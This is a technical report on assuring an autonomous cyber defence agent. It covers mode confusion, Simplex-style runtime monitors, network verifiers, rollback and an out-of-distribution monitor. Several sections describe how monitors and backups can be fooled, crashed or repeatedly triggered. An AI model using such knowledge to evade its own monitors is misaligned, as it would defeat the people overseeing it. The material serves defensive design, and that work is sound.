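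| Feature | Meaning | Example in a defence agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous interface | One display or command can mean two things | Typing "30" sets a time limit in minutes in one mode and a confidence threshold in per cent in another |
| Inconsistent behaviour | Similar commands work differently | "Release" reconnects a laptop at once, but only sends a request for approval if the machine is a server |
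| Indirect mode change | The mode changes without a command from the operator | A contractor's laptop joins the network, and the agent stops isolating machines |
| Lack of feedback | The operator cannot see something they need to know | The console lists past isolations but not which are still in force |
| Limits on the operator's authority | The system refuses or overrides a command | The agent blocks a reconnection because it is confident that the machine is infected |
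| Unintended side effect | A command does something besides what the operator wanted | Closing an alert also cancels the time limit on an isolation |

Rodriguez and colleagues looked for these features in a flight management system based loosely on that of the MD-11 airliner, with many details invented. In one case, the aircraft exceeds a speed limit during a descent, and the system levels it off without a command. The pilot sees a message about the speed, but nothing shows that the mode has changed or that the descent has stopped. In another, the pilot must use the speed brakes when the message "add drag" appears, but doesn't need to act on "reduce drag" because the system will add thrust by itself. A pilot who has learned how to respond to one message could easily respond wrongly to the other.

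Indirect mode changes are especially hard to avoid in a defence agent. In the factory agent's mode table, staff can take control and hand it back, but alerts, timers and checks cause the other changes. These automatic changes limit the damage the agent can do, but they also give staff more chances to lose track of its mode. Designers who add safeguards should therefore check again for mode confusion.

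### Rushby's method

Leveson's group inspects a design for features on its list. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) used a computer to search for sequences of events that would leave the operator with a false belief. He demonstrated the method on an incident from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated DC-9 and MD-88 missions.

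In the incident, the crew had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. The captain entered that altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function that levels the aircraft off at the chosen height. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot began to level the aircraft off, which disarmed the capture function. A tenth of a second later, the captain adjusted the rate of climb, which switched the autopilot back to an ordinary climb. With the capture function disarmed, the autopilot would not stop that climb at 5,000 feet. The captain noticed as the aircraft passed that altitude and remarked, "Oops, it didn't arm." The aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

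Rushby's analysis has four steps.

1. Describe the system as a state machine, which is a list of the states it can be in and the events that move it between them. Rushby needed only two variables: the autopilot's climb mode, with four possible values, and whether altitude capture was armed. The events were the pilot's commands, approaching the chosen altitude and reaching it.
2. Describe the operator's beliefs as a second state machine. Rushby's pilot believes that capture, once armed, stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot turns it off. The aircraft's approach to the altitude changes nothing in this machine.
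3. Combine the two machines and state what it means for them to agree. Here, the pilot should believe that capture is on exactly when it is armed or the autopilot is already levelling off.
4. Run a model checker, a program that tries the possible events in every order until it finds a disagreement or runs out of new states.

The model checker found the sequence from the NASA study in 0.24 seconds. Leveson and a colleague had already found the problem by hand and suggested a repair, so Rushby tried their repair first. The model checker then found two more problems.

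| Design | Sequence that the search found | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Arm capture, approach the altitude, select a vertical speed | The pilot expects to level off, but the aircraft will keep climbing |
| Capture stays armed until the autopilot holds an altitude | Arm capture, select "altitude hold" | The pilot thinks capture is armed, but the autopilot has disarmed it |
| "Altitude hold" suspends capture without disarming it | Arm capture, approach the altitude, press the capture button again | The pilot thinks capture is off, but the aircraft is still levelling off |
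| The capture button does nothing while the aircraft is levelling off | None | None |

The search covered all seven reachable states of the final design and found no disagreement. The repair suggested by Leveson and her colleague, who had warned that their change might have other effects, also had the second problem. Repairs to a defence agent's modes could introduce new problems in the same way, so the search should be repeated after each one.

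Rushby also modelled a forgetful pilot, whose belief could flip at any moment. This produced many disagreements. He then added a light to show when capture was armed, and assumed that the pilot would look at it before every command. The pilot's belief was then always correct immediately after a command.

Rushby did not know whether his model matched the real MD-88 autopilot, and he presents the work as a demonstration. The method also leaves out attention and workload, which mattered a great deal at Strasbourg. A model with a perfectly attentive pilot would probably have missed the confusion there, because the most likely explanations include a pilot forgetting to press the mode button or pressing it without success. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) later combined the exhaustive search with simulations of pilots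 and automation over time.

### A pause that expires

The method can find a problem in the factory agent with only a small model. Suppose the owner lets the agent isolate an enterprise server that production does not depend on, and the console has a "pause" button that stops the agent from isolating anything for 60 minutes. The operator knows about the button but not the time limit.

The agent has isolated the server, and its alert stays open throughout. The model has three variables: whether the agent is active or paused, whether the operator believes it is active or paused, and whether the server is connected or isolated. Five events can change them.

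| Event | When it can happen | Agent | Operator's belief | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator pauses the agent | Any time | Becomes paused | Becomes paused | No change |
| Operator resumes the agent | Any time | Becomes active | Becomes active | No change |
| Pause expires | The agent is paused | Becomes active | No change | No change |
| Operator reconnects the server | The server is isolated | No change | No change | Becomes connected |
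| Agent isolates the server | The agent is active and the server is connected | No change | No change | Becomes isolated |

The model does not need a clock, because a single event, "pause expires", can replace the 60-minute timer. Rushby similarly replaced the aircraft's altitude with two events. The condition to check is that the agent is always in the mode the operator believes it is in.

Three variables with two values each give eight combinations, six of which are reachable. In two of these six, the agent is active while the operator believes it is paused, which violates the condition. The following sequence passes through both.

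| Minute | Event | Agent | Operator's belief | Server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starting position | Active | Active | Isolated |
| 0 | Operator pauses the agent | Paused | Paused | Isolated |
| 60 | Pause expires | Active | Paused | Isolated |
| 61 | Operator reconnects the server | Active | Paused | Connected |
| 61 | Agent isolates the server | Active | Paused | Isolated |

The mismatch begins at minute 60 but has no visible effect until minute 61, when the server disappears from the network again. The operator, who thinks the agent is paused, may suspect a cabling fault or an intruder and waste time looking for one.

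The simplest repair is to remove the time limit. The model then has only four reachable states, and the agent's mode matches the operator's belief in all of them. But an operator who pauses the agent and goes home would leave the factory undefended until someone remembered to resume it. So besides checking that the two state machines agree, the team must check a second condition, such as a maximum time without protection.

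Another option is to keep the time limit and display the agent's mode prominently on the console. In a model where the operator reads the display before every command, as Rushby's pilot did, the search finds no false belief after a command. However, reading the display and giving the command are a single event in that model. An operator could read "paused" one second before the limit and reconnect the server one second after it. In the NASA simulation, the autopilot changed mode only a tenth of a second before the captain turned the dial. If reading and acting are separate events in the model, the search finds this problem.

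A better repair is to change what happens when the pause expires. Instead of becoming active, the agent could move to a mode in which it only recommends isolation, and the console could alert the person on call. Only a person could make the agent active again. The operator may still believe that the agent is paused when it is in fact recommending, but this difference does not matter when reconnecting a server, because the agent will not isolate it in either mode. The condition then becomes:

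*Whenever the operator believes the agent is paused, the agent cannot isolate a machine.*

The repaired model also has six reachable states, and all six satisfy this condition. But the repair means that the agent must wait for approval if an attacker strikes after the pause expires. If nobody answers the alert, the server could stay unprotected all night. The owner has to judge whether that risk is worse than the risk of the agent reversing an operator's decision.

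An operator may also forget about the pause and think the agent is protecting the network when it is not. Rushby's light would not necessarily help, because his pilot looks at it before giving a command, and this operator sees no reason to give one. The agent therefore needs to keep reminding the person on duty for as long as it cannot act.

### Evidence about real operators

A model checker can show that a design will mislead anyone who holds a particular belief, but not how many people hold it. Rushby suggests taking the operator's beliefs from training material or the instruction manual. If the factory agent's manual reads "pause stops the agent until you resume it", a search based on the manual would find the mistake before anyone on a night shift used the software. Rodriguez and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that the pilot's guide and the software's specification gave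 different conditions for starting a descent.

The evidence about how people behave is strongest for pilots. The NASA study observed five cases in which an aircraft deviated from its assigned altitude, all with professional crews on realistic two-hour missions. In *Finding Safety-Critical Causes of Mode Confusion Using Model Checking*, Byrnes and Sturton (2019) extended the search to an automated system for drivers and found 52 transitions that violated at least one of their rules for a clear interface. This shows that the problem is not confined to cockpits, but counting design flaws does not measure how often drivers were confused.

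The Strasbourg investigation suggests that trust affects how closely people watch automation. The Commission of Investigation reasoned that an operator who trusts a system checks it rarely and may miss a problem, while one who distrusts it checks constantly and may become overloaded. An operator can also trust some functions more than others. The captain seemed wary of the A320 in general but probably had almost complete confidence that the autopilot would do as he asked. The investigators acknowledged that some of their conclusions about the cockpit's design were subjective, so this account is a reasonable interpretation of one crew's behaviour rather than a measured effect.

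Mode confusion could be more or less of a problem for security analysts than for pilots. Analysts usually have more time than a crew on final approach, but they may watch hundreds of machines and have no colleague whose job is to call out mode changes. Researchers could measure the confusion by having analysts handle simulated incidents alongside an agent and asking them, at unexpected moments, which mode it was in and what would happen if they reconnected a particular machine. Wrong answers would reveal mode confusion even when it caused no harm. Microsoft's figures for precision and speed describe the software's performance, so they can't show how well customers' staff understand it.

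A certifier would need such data wherever a safety case relies on staff to catch the agent's mistakes. European rules for autopilots required the probability of a catastrophic failure to be below one in a billion per flight hour. But the autopilot could not detect some faults, such as the corruption of a value set by the pilot, and the consequences then depended on whether the crew noticed. The Strasbourg crew did not notice that they were descending at about four times the intended rate. A very low failure rate for the software is weak evidence that the whole system is safe if it rests on an untested assumption that the operator is reliable.

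Training should also cover ordinary use. The Commission found that Air Inter's A320 training was among the best internationally but concentrated on emergencies and how the systems worked, at the expense of normal operation. Serious problems with this generation of aircraft seemed to come more from misuse of working systems than from technical failures. For the factory, practising how to pause the agent, reconnect a server and hand over to the next shift may be as useful as rehearsing a major attack.

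### Shifts, many agents and learned behaviour

The worked example has one operator, but a factory has several. If someone on the evening shift pauses the agent at 21:30 and leaves at 22:00, the night operator may not know about the pause. A model can include a separate belief for each person, and the search will quickly find the mismatch. Fixing it is harder because that depends on people telling each other what they have done. Airline pilots sit side by side and have strict procedures for this, yet the two at Strasbourg pursued different plans for much of the approach and skipped many of the required announcements.

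Two operators can also undo the earlier repair. One might reconnect the server, confident that the agent is paused, just as the other reactivates the agent. The console could reduce this risk by sending the mode the operator last saw with each command. If the mode had since changed, the mode controller would reject the command and ask the operator to confirm it. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts a broader hazard analysis to systems in which people and automated controllers interact. Such an analysis could examine handovers and communication, which a small state machine leaves out.

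A large network might have a separate agent on every machine. Suppose each agent has four modes and the operator can hold four possible beliefs about which one it is in. One agent then has 16 combinations, six have about 17 million and 100 have about 10¹²⁰. Rushby describes tens of millions of states as routine for a model checker, and some methods handle many more. If the agents are identical and do not affect one another, checking one may be enough. But no operator can remember the modes of 100 agents. Giving the whole network a single mode would make the system easier to understand, but one unfamiliar laptop could stop containment everywhere.

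Learned behaviour causes a different difficulty, because operators can tell from the mode what the agent may do but not what it will do. An autopilot in vertical speed mode tries to climb or descend at the rate set on the dial. A learned agent in a mode that permits containment may isolate a laptop after one alert and ignore a similar alert an hour later. After retraining, it may behave differently while the console shows the same label. Mujtaba and colleagues' adaptive shaping adds a similar hidden change whenever it switches to the operators' priorities. Operators would need to see that switch on the console, as they would any other mode change.

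The model can allow the learned agent to take any action its mode permits, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do. Rushby made a similar simplification by allowing events in orders that would be physically impossible for an aircraft. If the loose model satisfies a safety condition, the real system will too, provided that the model includes everything the system can do. This works well for the condition on the paused agent, because the mode controller blocks every isolation. It is less helpful to an operator who wants to know whether an active agent will isolate a particular laptop, because the model can show only that it might.

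### Attackers who provoke mode changes

An airline might reasonably tolerate a mismatch that requires a very unlikely sequence of events, but an attacker can produce such a sequence deliberately. For example, an attacker could connect an unfamiliar device to send the factory agent back to Observe, which does more harm if the staff still believe the agent is containing infected machines. An exhaustive search suits this threat because it finds possible sequences regardless of their likelihood. However, the team's model has to include attacker actions such as connecting devices, planting alerts and using a stolen operator account.

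Attackers can also try to make people turn the agent off. Air Inter tested ground proximity alarms in 1976 and 1977 but decided against installing them, in particular because they gave too many false warnings. The Commission concluded that such an alarm would have sounded 18 seconds before the Strasbourg crash, and that the crew would very probably have responded. Those false warnings were accidental, but an intruder could deliberately cause false isolations until the factory's staff paused the agent to get work done. A button that paused the agent for one machine at a time would let staff stop the false isolations without removing protection from the others.

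## Aircraft runtime assurance applied to network changes

The mode controller compares each action the agent proposes with a list, a counter and a clock. It does not predict how the action would affect the rest of the network, so it would let through a permitted action with an unforeseen effect. Aircraft engineers address a similar problem with runtime assurance. A simple, verified monitor predicts the result of each command from an unverified controller and replaces any command that would break a safety limit.

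### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design of this kind, Simplex, has four parts. It is decades old, but *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still uses it as the basis for controlling systems with learned components.

- The primary controller does the job. It may be a neural network, complicated software or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove that it is safe.
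- The backup controller does something much simpler, such as braking, whose effects engineers can verify.
- The monitor watches the system and the primary controller's commands for anything that would break a limit.
- The switch passes on either the primary controller's command or the backup's.

The monitor must act before a limit is broken. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but braking can no longer prevent a crash. Engineers therefore distinguish *allowed* states, which break no safety limit at present, from *recoverable* states. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a recoverable state as one from which every later state will be allowed if the backup takes over.

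For a car heading towards a wall, the recoverable states follow from the stopping distance. If the car is d metres away, moves at v metres per second and can slow by a metres per second every second, it can stop in time only if

v² ≤ 2ad

A car that can brake at 8 metres per second squared, 50 metres from a wall, can stop in time if it is travelling at no more than about 28 metres per second. At 30 metres per second it needs 56 metres to stop, so its state is allowed but not recoverable.

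Let R be the set of recoverable states, x the present state, and N(x, u) the set of all states that could follow if the system carried out command u. The monitor allows the command only if

N(x, u) ⊆ R

which means that every possible next state is recoverable. Otherwise the backup acts. A system that starts in R then never leaves it, because an allowed command leads only to states in R, and so does the backup.

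This proof relies on no assumption about the primary controller, so, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This would be a great advantage for the factory agent, because a proof about the monitor and the backup would still hold after retraining, while the agent's record of clean trials would not. Hobbs and colleagues add that the design still requires some confidence in the primary controller, since a system that keeps switching to the backup will not do its job.

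To test whether a state is recoverable, the monitor can use a set R that engineers calculated in advance, or it can simulate the backup from the predicted next state and check whether it stays within the limits. Calculating R in advance makes the check fast but becomes impractical for complex systems. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but its forecasts get less accurate the further ahead they go. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe. If the backup cannot find a new safe plan, the system follows the last one that passed the check.

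### The F-16's automatic recovery

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona. His F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The aircraft then levelled its wings and pulled up by itself, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continuously predicts the path an aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain plus a safety margin. If the path reaches that margin, the system takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. The pilot is the unverified primary controller, and the roll and pull-up are the backup. The designers chose one fixed manoeuvre over a custom path for each emergency because they could verify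 it beforehand and pilots already knew it from training.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, a count the company repeats in JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The figure comes from the manufacturer and covers only successes, so it does not show how often the system acted needlessly or too late. The earlier test record is more informative about reliability. The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. By the 3/n rule, this supports a failure rate of at most one in about 560 recoveries, for dives like those the testers flew. That rate is far higher than the one-in-a-billion standard of commercial aviation, but the system only has to work when the pilot has already failed, which is rare.

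The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to getting the system accepted. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn it off. So in 1995 the developers had pilots dive at the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. They concluded from the results that a recovery would not annoy an alert pilot if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. The monitor for a cyber defence agent needs the same sort of measurement, because staff will disable a safeguard that often blocks sensible containment.

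### What ASTM F3269 asks for

ASTM International, a standards organisation, has published the design as an aircraft standard, F3269. The 2017 edition covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still intended mainly for unmanned aircraft but may also apply to crewed aircraft and ground systems.

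The standard calls the unverified part the "complex function" and requires four assured components around it, meaning components with enough evidence of rigorous development. These are the monitor, the switch, one or more backups (called "recovery functions") and an *input manager*. Before the others use incoming data, the input manager rejects values outside a plausible range and checks whether independent measurements agree.

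ASTM also requires two boundaries. Crossing the inner one, the *trigger threshold*, starts a recovery. Crossing the outer one, the *predefined bounds*, means the whole arrangement has failed. The gap between them must leave enough time to detect the problem, switch over and complete the recovery. Designers should also specify an acceptable rate of false alarms and prevent rapid switching between the primary controller and the backup.

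A designer must calculate where the protection works at all. Let M₁, M₂ and so on be the sets of conditions in which each monitor can detect trouble, and F₁, F₂ and so on those in which each backup can deal with it. The coverage is

(M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (F₁ ∪ F₂ ∪ …)

and the designer must keep the system inside it. Suppose the factory's monitor can predict the effects of blocking an address and of wiping a server, but its backup can only undo the block. Then blocking is covered and wiping is not, however good the prediction.

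F3269 sets no numerical pass marks. A separate safety assessment determines the required rigour, and the standard warns designers not to use it to excuse a poor primary controller. When ASTM wrote it, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft with complex functions, so following it would strengthen an application without guaranteeing approval. One of its stated aims is to let developers upgrade the complex function after certification with as little change to the approval as possible. This offers the owner of a frequently retrained agent more than any other method examined so far.

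### A network verifier as the monitor

For a network, a *network verifier* would serve as the monitor. This software computes which machines could reach which others after a proposed change.

Testing every possible packet would be impractical, because the header fields that usually decide a packet's route (two addresses, two port numbers and a protocol) total 104 bits, giving about 2 × 10³¹ combinations. Verifiers instead rely on two facts described in *Delta-net* (Horn, Kheradmand and Prasad, 2017): a typical change affects only a small part of the network, and many different packets follow the same route. VeriFlow, a verifier from 2013, works roughly as follows.

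1. It intercepts the new rule before the network device receives it, and finds the packets that the rule could affect.
2. It sorts those packets into groups that every device treats alike.
3. For each group, it draws a graph of where each device would send the packets and follows the graph to the end.
4. It compares the result with the owner's rules. If the change would break one, the verifier can block it.

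Checking a rule change takes very little time. *VERCEL* (2024) tested several verifiers on data from Stanford's campus network and found that VeriFlow checked 96.1% of rule changes within 250 microseconds. The VERCEL tool averaged 53 microseconds, about an eighth of VeriFlow's average, which must therefore have been about 420. To raise the average that far, the slowest 4% of VeriFlow's checks must have averaged several milliseconds. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival tool, but even ten milliseconds of checking would make no practical difference, because Microsoft's software took 102 seconds to decide on isolation in the QNET attack.

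A verifier's coverage matters more than its speed. According to *VERCEL*, Delta-net was the fastest tool in the comparison but models only forwarding rules, which tell a device where to send a packet. Containment often works through filtering rules, which tell a device to drop a packet, so a verifier that ignored them would miss most of what the agent does. Equipment whose behaviour depends on past traffic is even harder to verify. For instance, a web cache can give a machine a file from a server that the machine is not allowed to contact. *Verifying Reachability in Networks with Mutable Datapaths* (2016) presents a tool that tests for this by checking whether content, as well as packets, can get from one machine to another.

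Research has since turned to larger networks. *Fine-grained Distributed Data Plane Verification with Intent-based Slicing* (2024), for example, splits the work among many verifiers. Some verification is also in everyday use. Amazon offers its cloud customers Reachability Analyzer, which works out from a virtual network's settings whether one machine can reach another. It analyses settings already in force, whereas a Simplex monitor has to check a change before it takes effect and be able to stop it.

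### Two proposed changes at the factory

Suppose the factory's owner gives the verifier three rules.

- Production: each of the three operational machines can reach the operational server.
- Management: the mode controller can reach every switch and firewall.
- Rate: the agent isolates no more than two machines an hour.

The management rule keeps the network recoverable. If a change cuts the path that carries commands to the switches, production may continue normally, but the mode controller can no longer undo any change, even one that is about to cause a failure.

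In both cases below, the agent has already isolated one machine in the past hour. In the first, it proposes to isolate user machine 4. In the second, a contractor's laptop has joined the operational subnet at 10.0.3.6, and the owner has amended R3 to let the agent isolate unfamiliar devices. The agent proposes to drop all traffic from the eight addresses 10.0.3.0 to 10.0.3.7, which include those of the three operational machines (10.0.3.2, 10.0.3.3 and 10.0.3.4).

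| Check | Isolate user machine 4 | Drop traffic from eight addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Operational machines that can reach the server | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Management path | Open | Open |
| Machines isolated within the hour | 2 | 5 |
| Decision | Apply | Refuse |

The mode controller might have allowed the second change, since the agent has permission to isolate the laptop and has used only one of its two isolations. The verifier finds that the rule would also cut off three machines the agent did not name. The verifier can therefore count the machines isolated instead of the commands issued.

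A change to several devices does not reach them all at once, so checking only the finished change is not always enough. If ten devices can update in any order, there are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations of updated and old devices, any of which could briefly break a rule. Simplex requires the monitor to check every possible next state, so the monitor would have to check all 1,023. Updating the devices in a fixed order and waiting for each to finish is easier, because it leaves only ten combinations to check.

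### Timed rollback as the backup

Network engineers already use a simple backup controller. An engineer who reconfigures a distant router risks cutting off the connection that carries the commands, so the engineer can apply the change provisionally. The router then restores its old settings unless the engineer confirms the change before a timer runs out. On Juniper's routers the command is "commit confirmed", and the default time limit is ten minutes.

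The timer runs on the router, so it works even when nobody can reach the router. Timed rollback makes more states recoverable, including some in which the management path is down. It is a useful second defence when an error in the verifier's map lets through a change that breaks the management rule.

Ten minutes would be too long for the factory. Its safety case counts any loss of the operational server that lasts more than a minute, so the timer and the restoration together must take less than 60 seconds. If restoring the old settings takes 10 seconds, someone has to confirm a good change within 50 seconds, which is not realistic for a night shift. A program separate from the agent should confirm changes instead, because the agent would confirm its own mistakes. The program could run a small test on each operational machine that logs in to the operational server, and confirm the change only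 if every log-in succeeds.

Rollback can remove a blocking rule that a defence agent has added to a switch, but it cannot recover files that the agent has deleted or a disk that it has overwritten. In ASTM's terms, removing files and restoring machines are outside the coverage unless the system first takes a copy. The mode controller could require that copy for user machines, but this would slow the response.

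Another weakness is that the backup works only if the old settings were good. They may predate a machine that production now needs, or contain the opening the intruder used. One answer, suggested by Mehmood and colleagues' approach, is for the verifier to check before each change that the saved settings would still satisfy the owner's rules. The rollback should also undo only the latest change, because restoring last night's settings in full would reconnect every machine the agent had isolated since.

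### Paths that work and services that don't

A verifier can prove that the operational machines can reach the operational server, but not that anyone can use it. For example, isolating the enterprise server that checks passwords would satisfy the production rule as written but still stop production. Once somebody knows about the path from the operational server to the password server, the owner can add it to the rules. The log-in test offers some protection against breaking unrecorded dependencies, because it would fail within seconds and the change would expire. However, both the rules and the test would miss an unrecorded dependency that matters only at the end of the month.

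A verifier also cannot determine whether a machine is compromised. An intruder on one of the operational machines uses the same path to the server as the machine's rightful operator, and the production rule keeps that path open for both. Adding rules cannot fix this. But an owner can also write rules that forbid certain paths, and these help with containment. After the agent isolates user machine 4, alerts alone could not establish that the isolation is complete, but the verifier can prove that no packet from the machine can reach any other, even by a forgotten second route.

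### When a refusal helps the intruder

For an F-16, hitting the ground is worse than any needless pull-up, so the backup is always the right choice near the limit. The possible harms to a network have no such fixed ranking. If an intruder controls the operational server and is about to damage the machinery, isolating the server may be the best option, but the verifier will reject it because it breaks the production rule.

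The mathematics has the same gap. In Simplex, the backup has to keep the system in allowed states whatever happens around it, but rolling back a setting does not stop an attack, so the recoverable set can describe the network's settings but not the intruder's progress. This still fits the safety case's first top claim, about interruptions the agent itself causes. The verifier gives almost no support to the second top claim, about how often attackers get through, and a strict verifier can make it harder to meet.

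Part of the answer is to modify a bad command instead of rejecting it. Hobbs and colleagues describe a family of monitors that pick the safe command closest to the one requested:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_requested‖², subject to u being safe

A verifier could search for the narrowest rule that still deals with the suspect device, although it cannot adjust a network command slightly as it could a number. In the factory example, it would find that dropping only the traffic from 10.0.3.6 passes all three checks. This rule would cut off the laptop and let production continue.

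There may be no narrower rule that works for an infected operational server. The owner then has to provide a way to override the refusal, such as an on-call engineer who can grant a single, time-limited exception. Auto GCAS similarly lets pilots interrupt a recovery, turn the system off or select a mode with smaller margins for low flying.

### Attacks on the monitor and the backup

The Simplex proof assumes nothing about the primary controller, so it still holds if an intruder takes over the agent. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) mentions a 2018 design for this case, in which the unverified controller may be under an undetectable cyberattack. The intruder could still misuse the actions the agent is allowed to take, for example by isolating the security team's own computers at two an hour.

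The monitor's information is an easier target. Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL, the Air Force Research Laboratory, and terrain barely changes. A verifier relies on a map of the network that changes every week, and builds it partly from what the switches report. A compromised switch could report one set of rules and apply another. The input manager in F3269 looks for implausible or inconsistent data, which detects broken sensors much more reliably than it detects carefully falsified data. Sending test packets along the most important paths would provide stronger evidence, because a false report does not change where a packet goes.

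An intruder may also try to trigger the backup. Suppose the agent isolates an infected user machine, and the intruder uses a second machine to flood the operational server with traffic. The log-in test fails, nobody confirms the change, and the rollback reconnects the infected machine. The mode controller could also run the test before each change, to avoid rolling back the isolation because of a fault that already existed, but this fails if the intruder starts the flood after that first test. If production is not known to need the user machine, the owner might prefer the controller to keep it isolated and call a person, although the interruption would last longer if production does need it.

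An intruder could also make the agent useless by repeatedly triggering the backup. Hobbs and colleagues describe *latched* designs, in which the backup keeps control until a separate condition is met. At the factory, the backup could keep control after the second trigger in an hour until a person approves returning it to the agent.

### Fail-open or fail-closed

The verifier itself can crash. A safeguard that fails *open* lets everything through when it stops working, and one that fails *closed* lets nothing through. Auto GCAS fails open, so if a subsystem it depends on has failed, it does not attempt a recovery and the pilot flies on without protection. This is sensible because the pilot is trained and usually competent, while a recovery based on faulty navigation data could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

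The factory should make the opposite choice, because its primary controller is the component that nobody has verified. If the verifier stops, the mode controller should refuse the agent's changes and let it only recommend them. The term "fail closed" can mislead here, because a verifier that fails closed to changes leaves the network open to traffic, including the intruder's, while a firewall that fails closed blocks traffic. The owner has to decide separately for each device whether it should fail open or closed. A firewall between the user machines and the enterprise servers might fail closed, which would interrupt office work for an afternoon, but one between the operational machines and their server would have to fail open, because failing closed would stop production.

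If all changes are blocked when the verifier fails, an intruder has a reason to crash it, since that would disarm the agent. A second verifier from another developer would help. The owner can also prepare a list of changes that the verifier has already checked, much as the F-16 carries a manoeuvre that engineers verified on the ground. In Contain mode, the agent may isolate up to three of the five user machines at once, which allows 5 + 10 + 10 = 25 combinations. The verifier can check all 25 whenever the network changes. If it then crashes during an attack, the agent can still use the combinations that passed, provided that the network has not changed since the last check.

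## The Vanderbilt agent that detects unfamiliar situations

A network verifier can predict what a change will do to the network, but it cannot determine whether the agent proposing the change has met a similar situation before. SACE calls for evidence that a system recognises when it has left its operating context. Researchers at Vanderbilt University have built an agent for the CAGE 2 factory network with a monitor for this purpose. The monitor checks for *out-of-distribution* situations, meaning those unlike the ones the agent met in training.

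### A behaviour tree with learned parts

The agent is a behaviour tree, a hierarchy of conditions and actions that the software works through from the top at every time step. Each node returns success, failure or "still running" to the node above it. Some nodes run their children in order until one fails, and others run them until one succeeds. *Designing Robust Cyber-Defense Agents with Evolving Behavior Trees* (Potteiger, Samaddar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tree that does three things at each step.

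1. It identifies the attacker. A neural network examines the last five observations and judges whether the attacker is behaving like Meander or B-line.
2. It chooses a kind of move, using a neural network trained against that attacker.
3. It runs the matching branch and skips the others. One branch monitors or analyses machines, another sets up decoys by a fixed rule, and a third removes malicious files or restores a machine.

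This structure is easier to inspect than a single neural network. If the agent restores a healthy server, a record of the tree's steps shows whether it misidentified the attacker or identified the attacker correctly but chose a bad response. A reviewer can also find every branch that can restore a machine. But the tree doesn't explain what happens inside the neural networks, so the record can show that the agent chose to restore a machine without showing why. Potteiger and colleagues say that the tree explains the agent's decisions at a high level, but they don't report testing whether operators understood those explanations.

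In tests, the tree helped most when the attacker changed tactics. In each of 1,000 simulated attacks, the attacker started as Meander and switched to B-line at a random point between steps 10 and 30. The agent that won the CAGE 2 competition picks its strategy once, at the start, and averaged a score of −32.03. The tree averaged −19.56, close to the −17.84 of a version that received notice of the switch from the simulator. Against attackers who kept to one strategy, the tree did slightly worse than the competition winner.

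### How the monitor works

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents* (Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos, 2024) added the monitor. Fifty-two bits describe the network, four for each of the thirteen machines. Two record the type of activity on the machine, and two record how far the attacker has compromised it.

The researchers ran the agent for 10,000 episodes of 100 steps against each attacker and recorded every transition, which consists of a state, the agent's action and the state that followed. This took about 27 hours per attacker. They stored the results in a "probabilistic neural network", which in this case works much like a table of counts. If N(s, a) is the number of times the agent took action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that state s′ followed, the estimated probability is

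Pr(s′ | s, a) = N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

During operation, the monitor looks up each transition and treats it as familiar only if it occurred in training and its probability is above a threshold, ρ.

Suppose the factory agent analysed a user machine 1,000 times in one particular state during training. The numbers here are invented.

| What followed | Times seen | Probability | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
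| No sign of an intruder | 700 | 0.700 | Familiar | Familiar |
| Signs of an intruder on that machine | 297 | 0.297 | Familiar | Familiar |
| Signs of an intruder on a second machine | 3 | 0.003 | Flagged | Familiar |
| Signs of an intruder on all three enterprise servers | 0 | 0 | Flagged | Flagged |

With a threshold above zero, the monitor can mistake an unpredictable situation for an unfamiliar one. If an action had 200 equally likely results, each would have a probability of 0.005, and a monitor with a threshold of 0.01 would flag every one of them, no matter how often the agent had seen it before.

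### What the experiments found

Samaddar and colleagues first tested the monitor against the attackers it was trained on, with 1,000 episodes for each. They counted an episode as flagged if the monitor flagged at least one transition in it.

| Threshold | Meander episodes flagged | B-line episodes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 782 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

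The researchers chose a threshold of zero for the remaining experiments, so the monitor flags only transitions that never occurred in training. Because the attackers were familiar, the counts of 15 and 1 are best read as false alarms. One flagged episode in 1,000 supports an upper limit of about one in 210 on the false alarm rate, using the same calculation as for the safety case.

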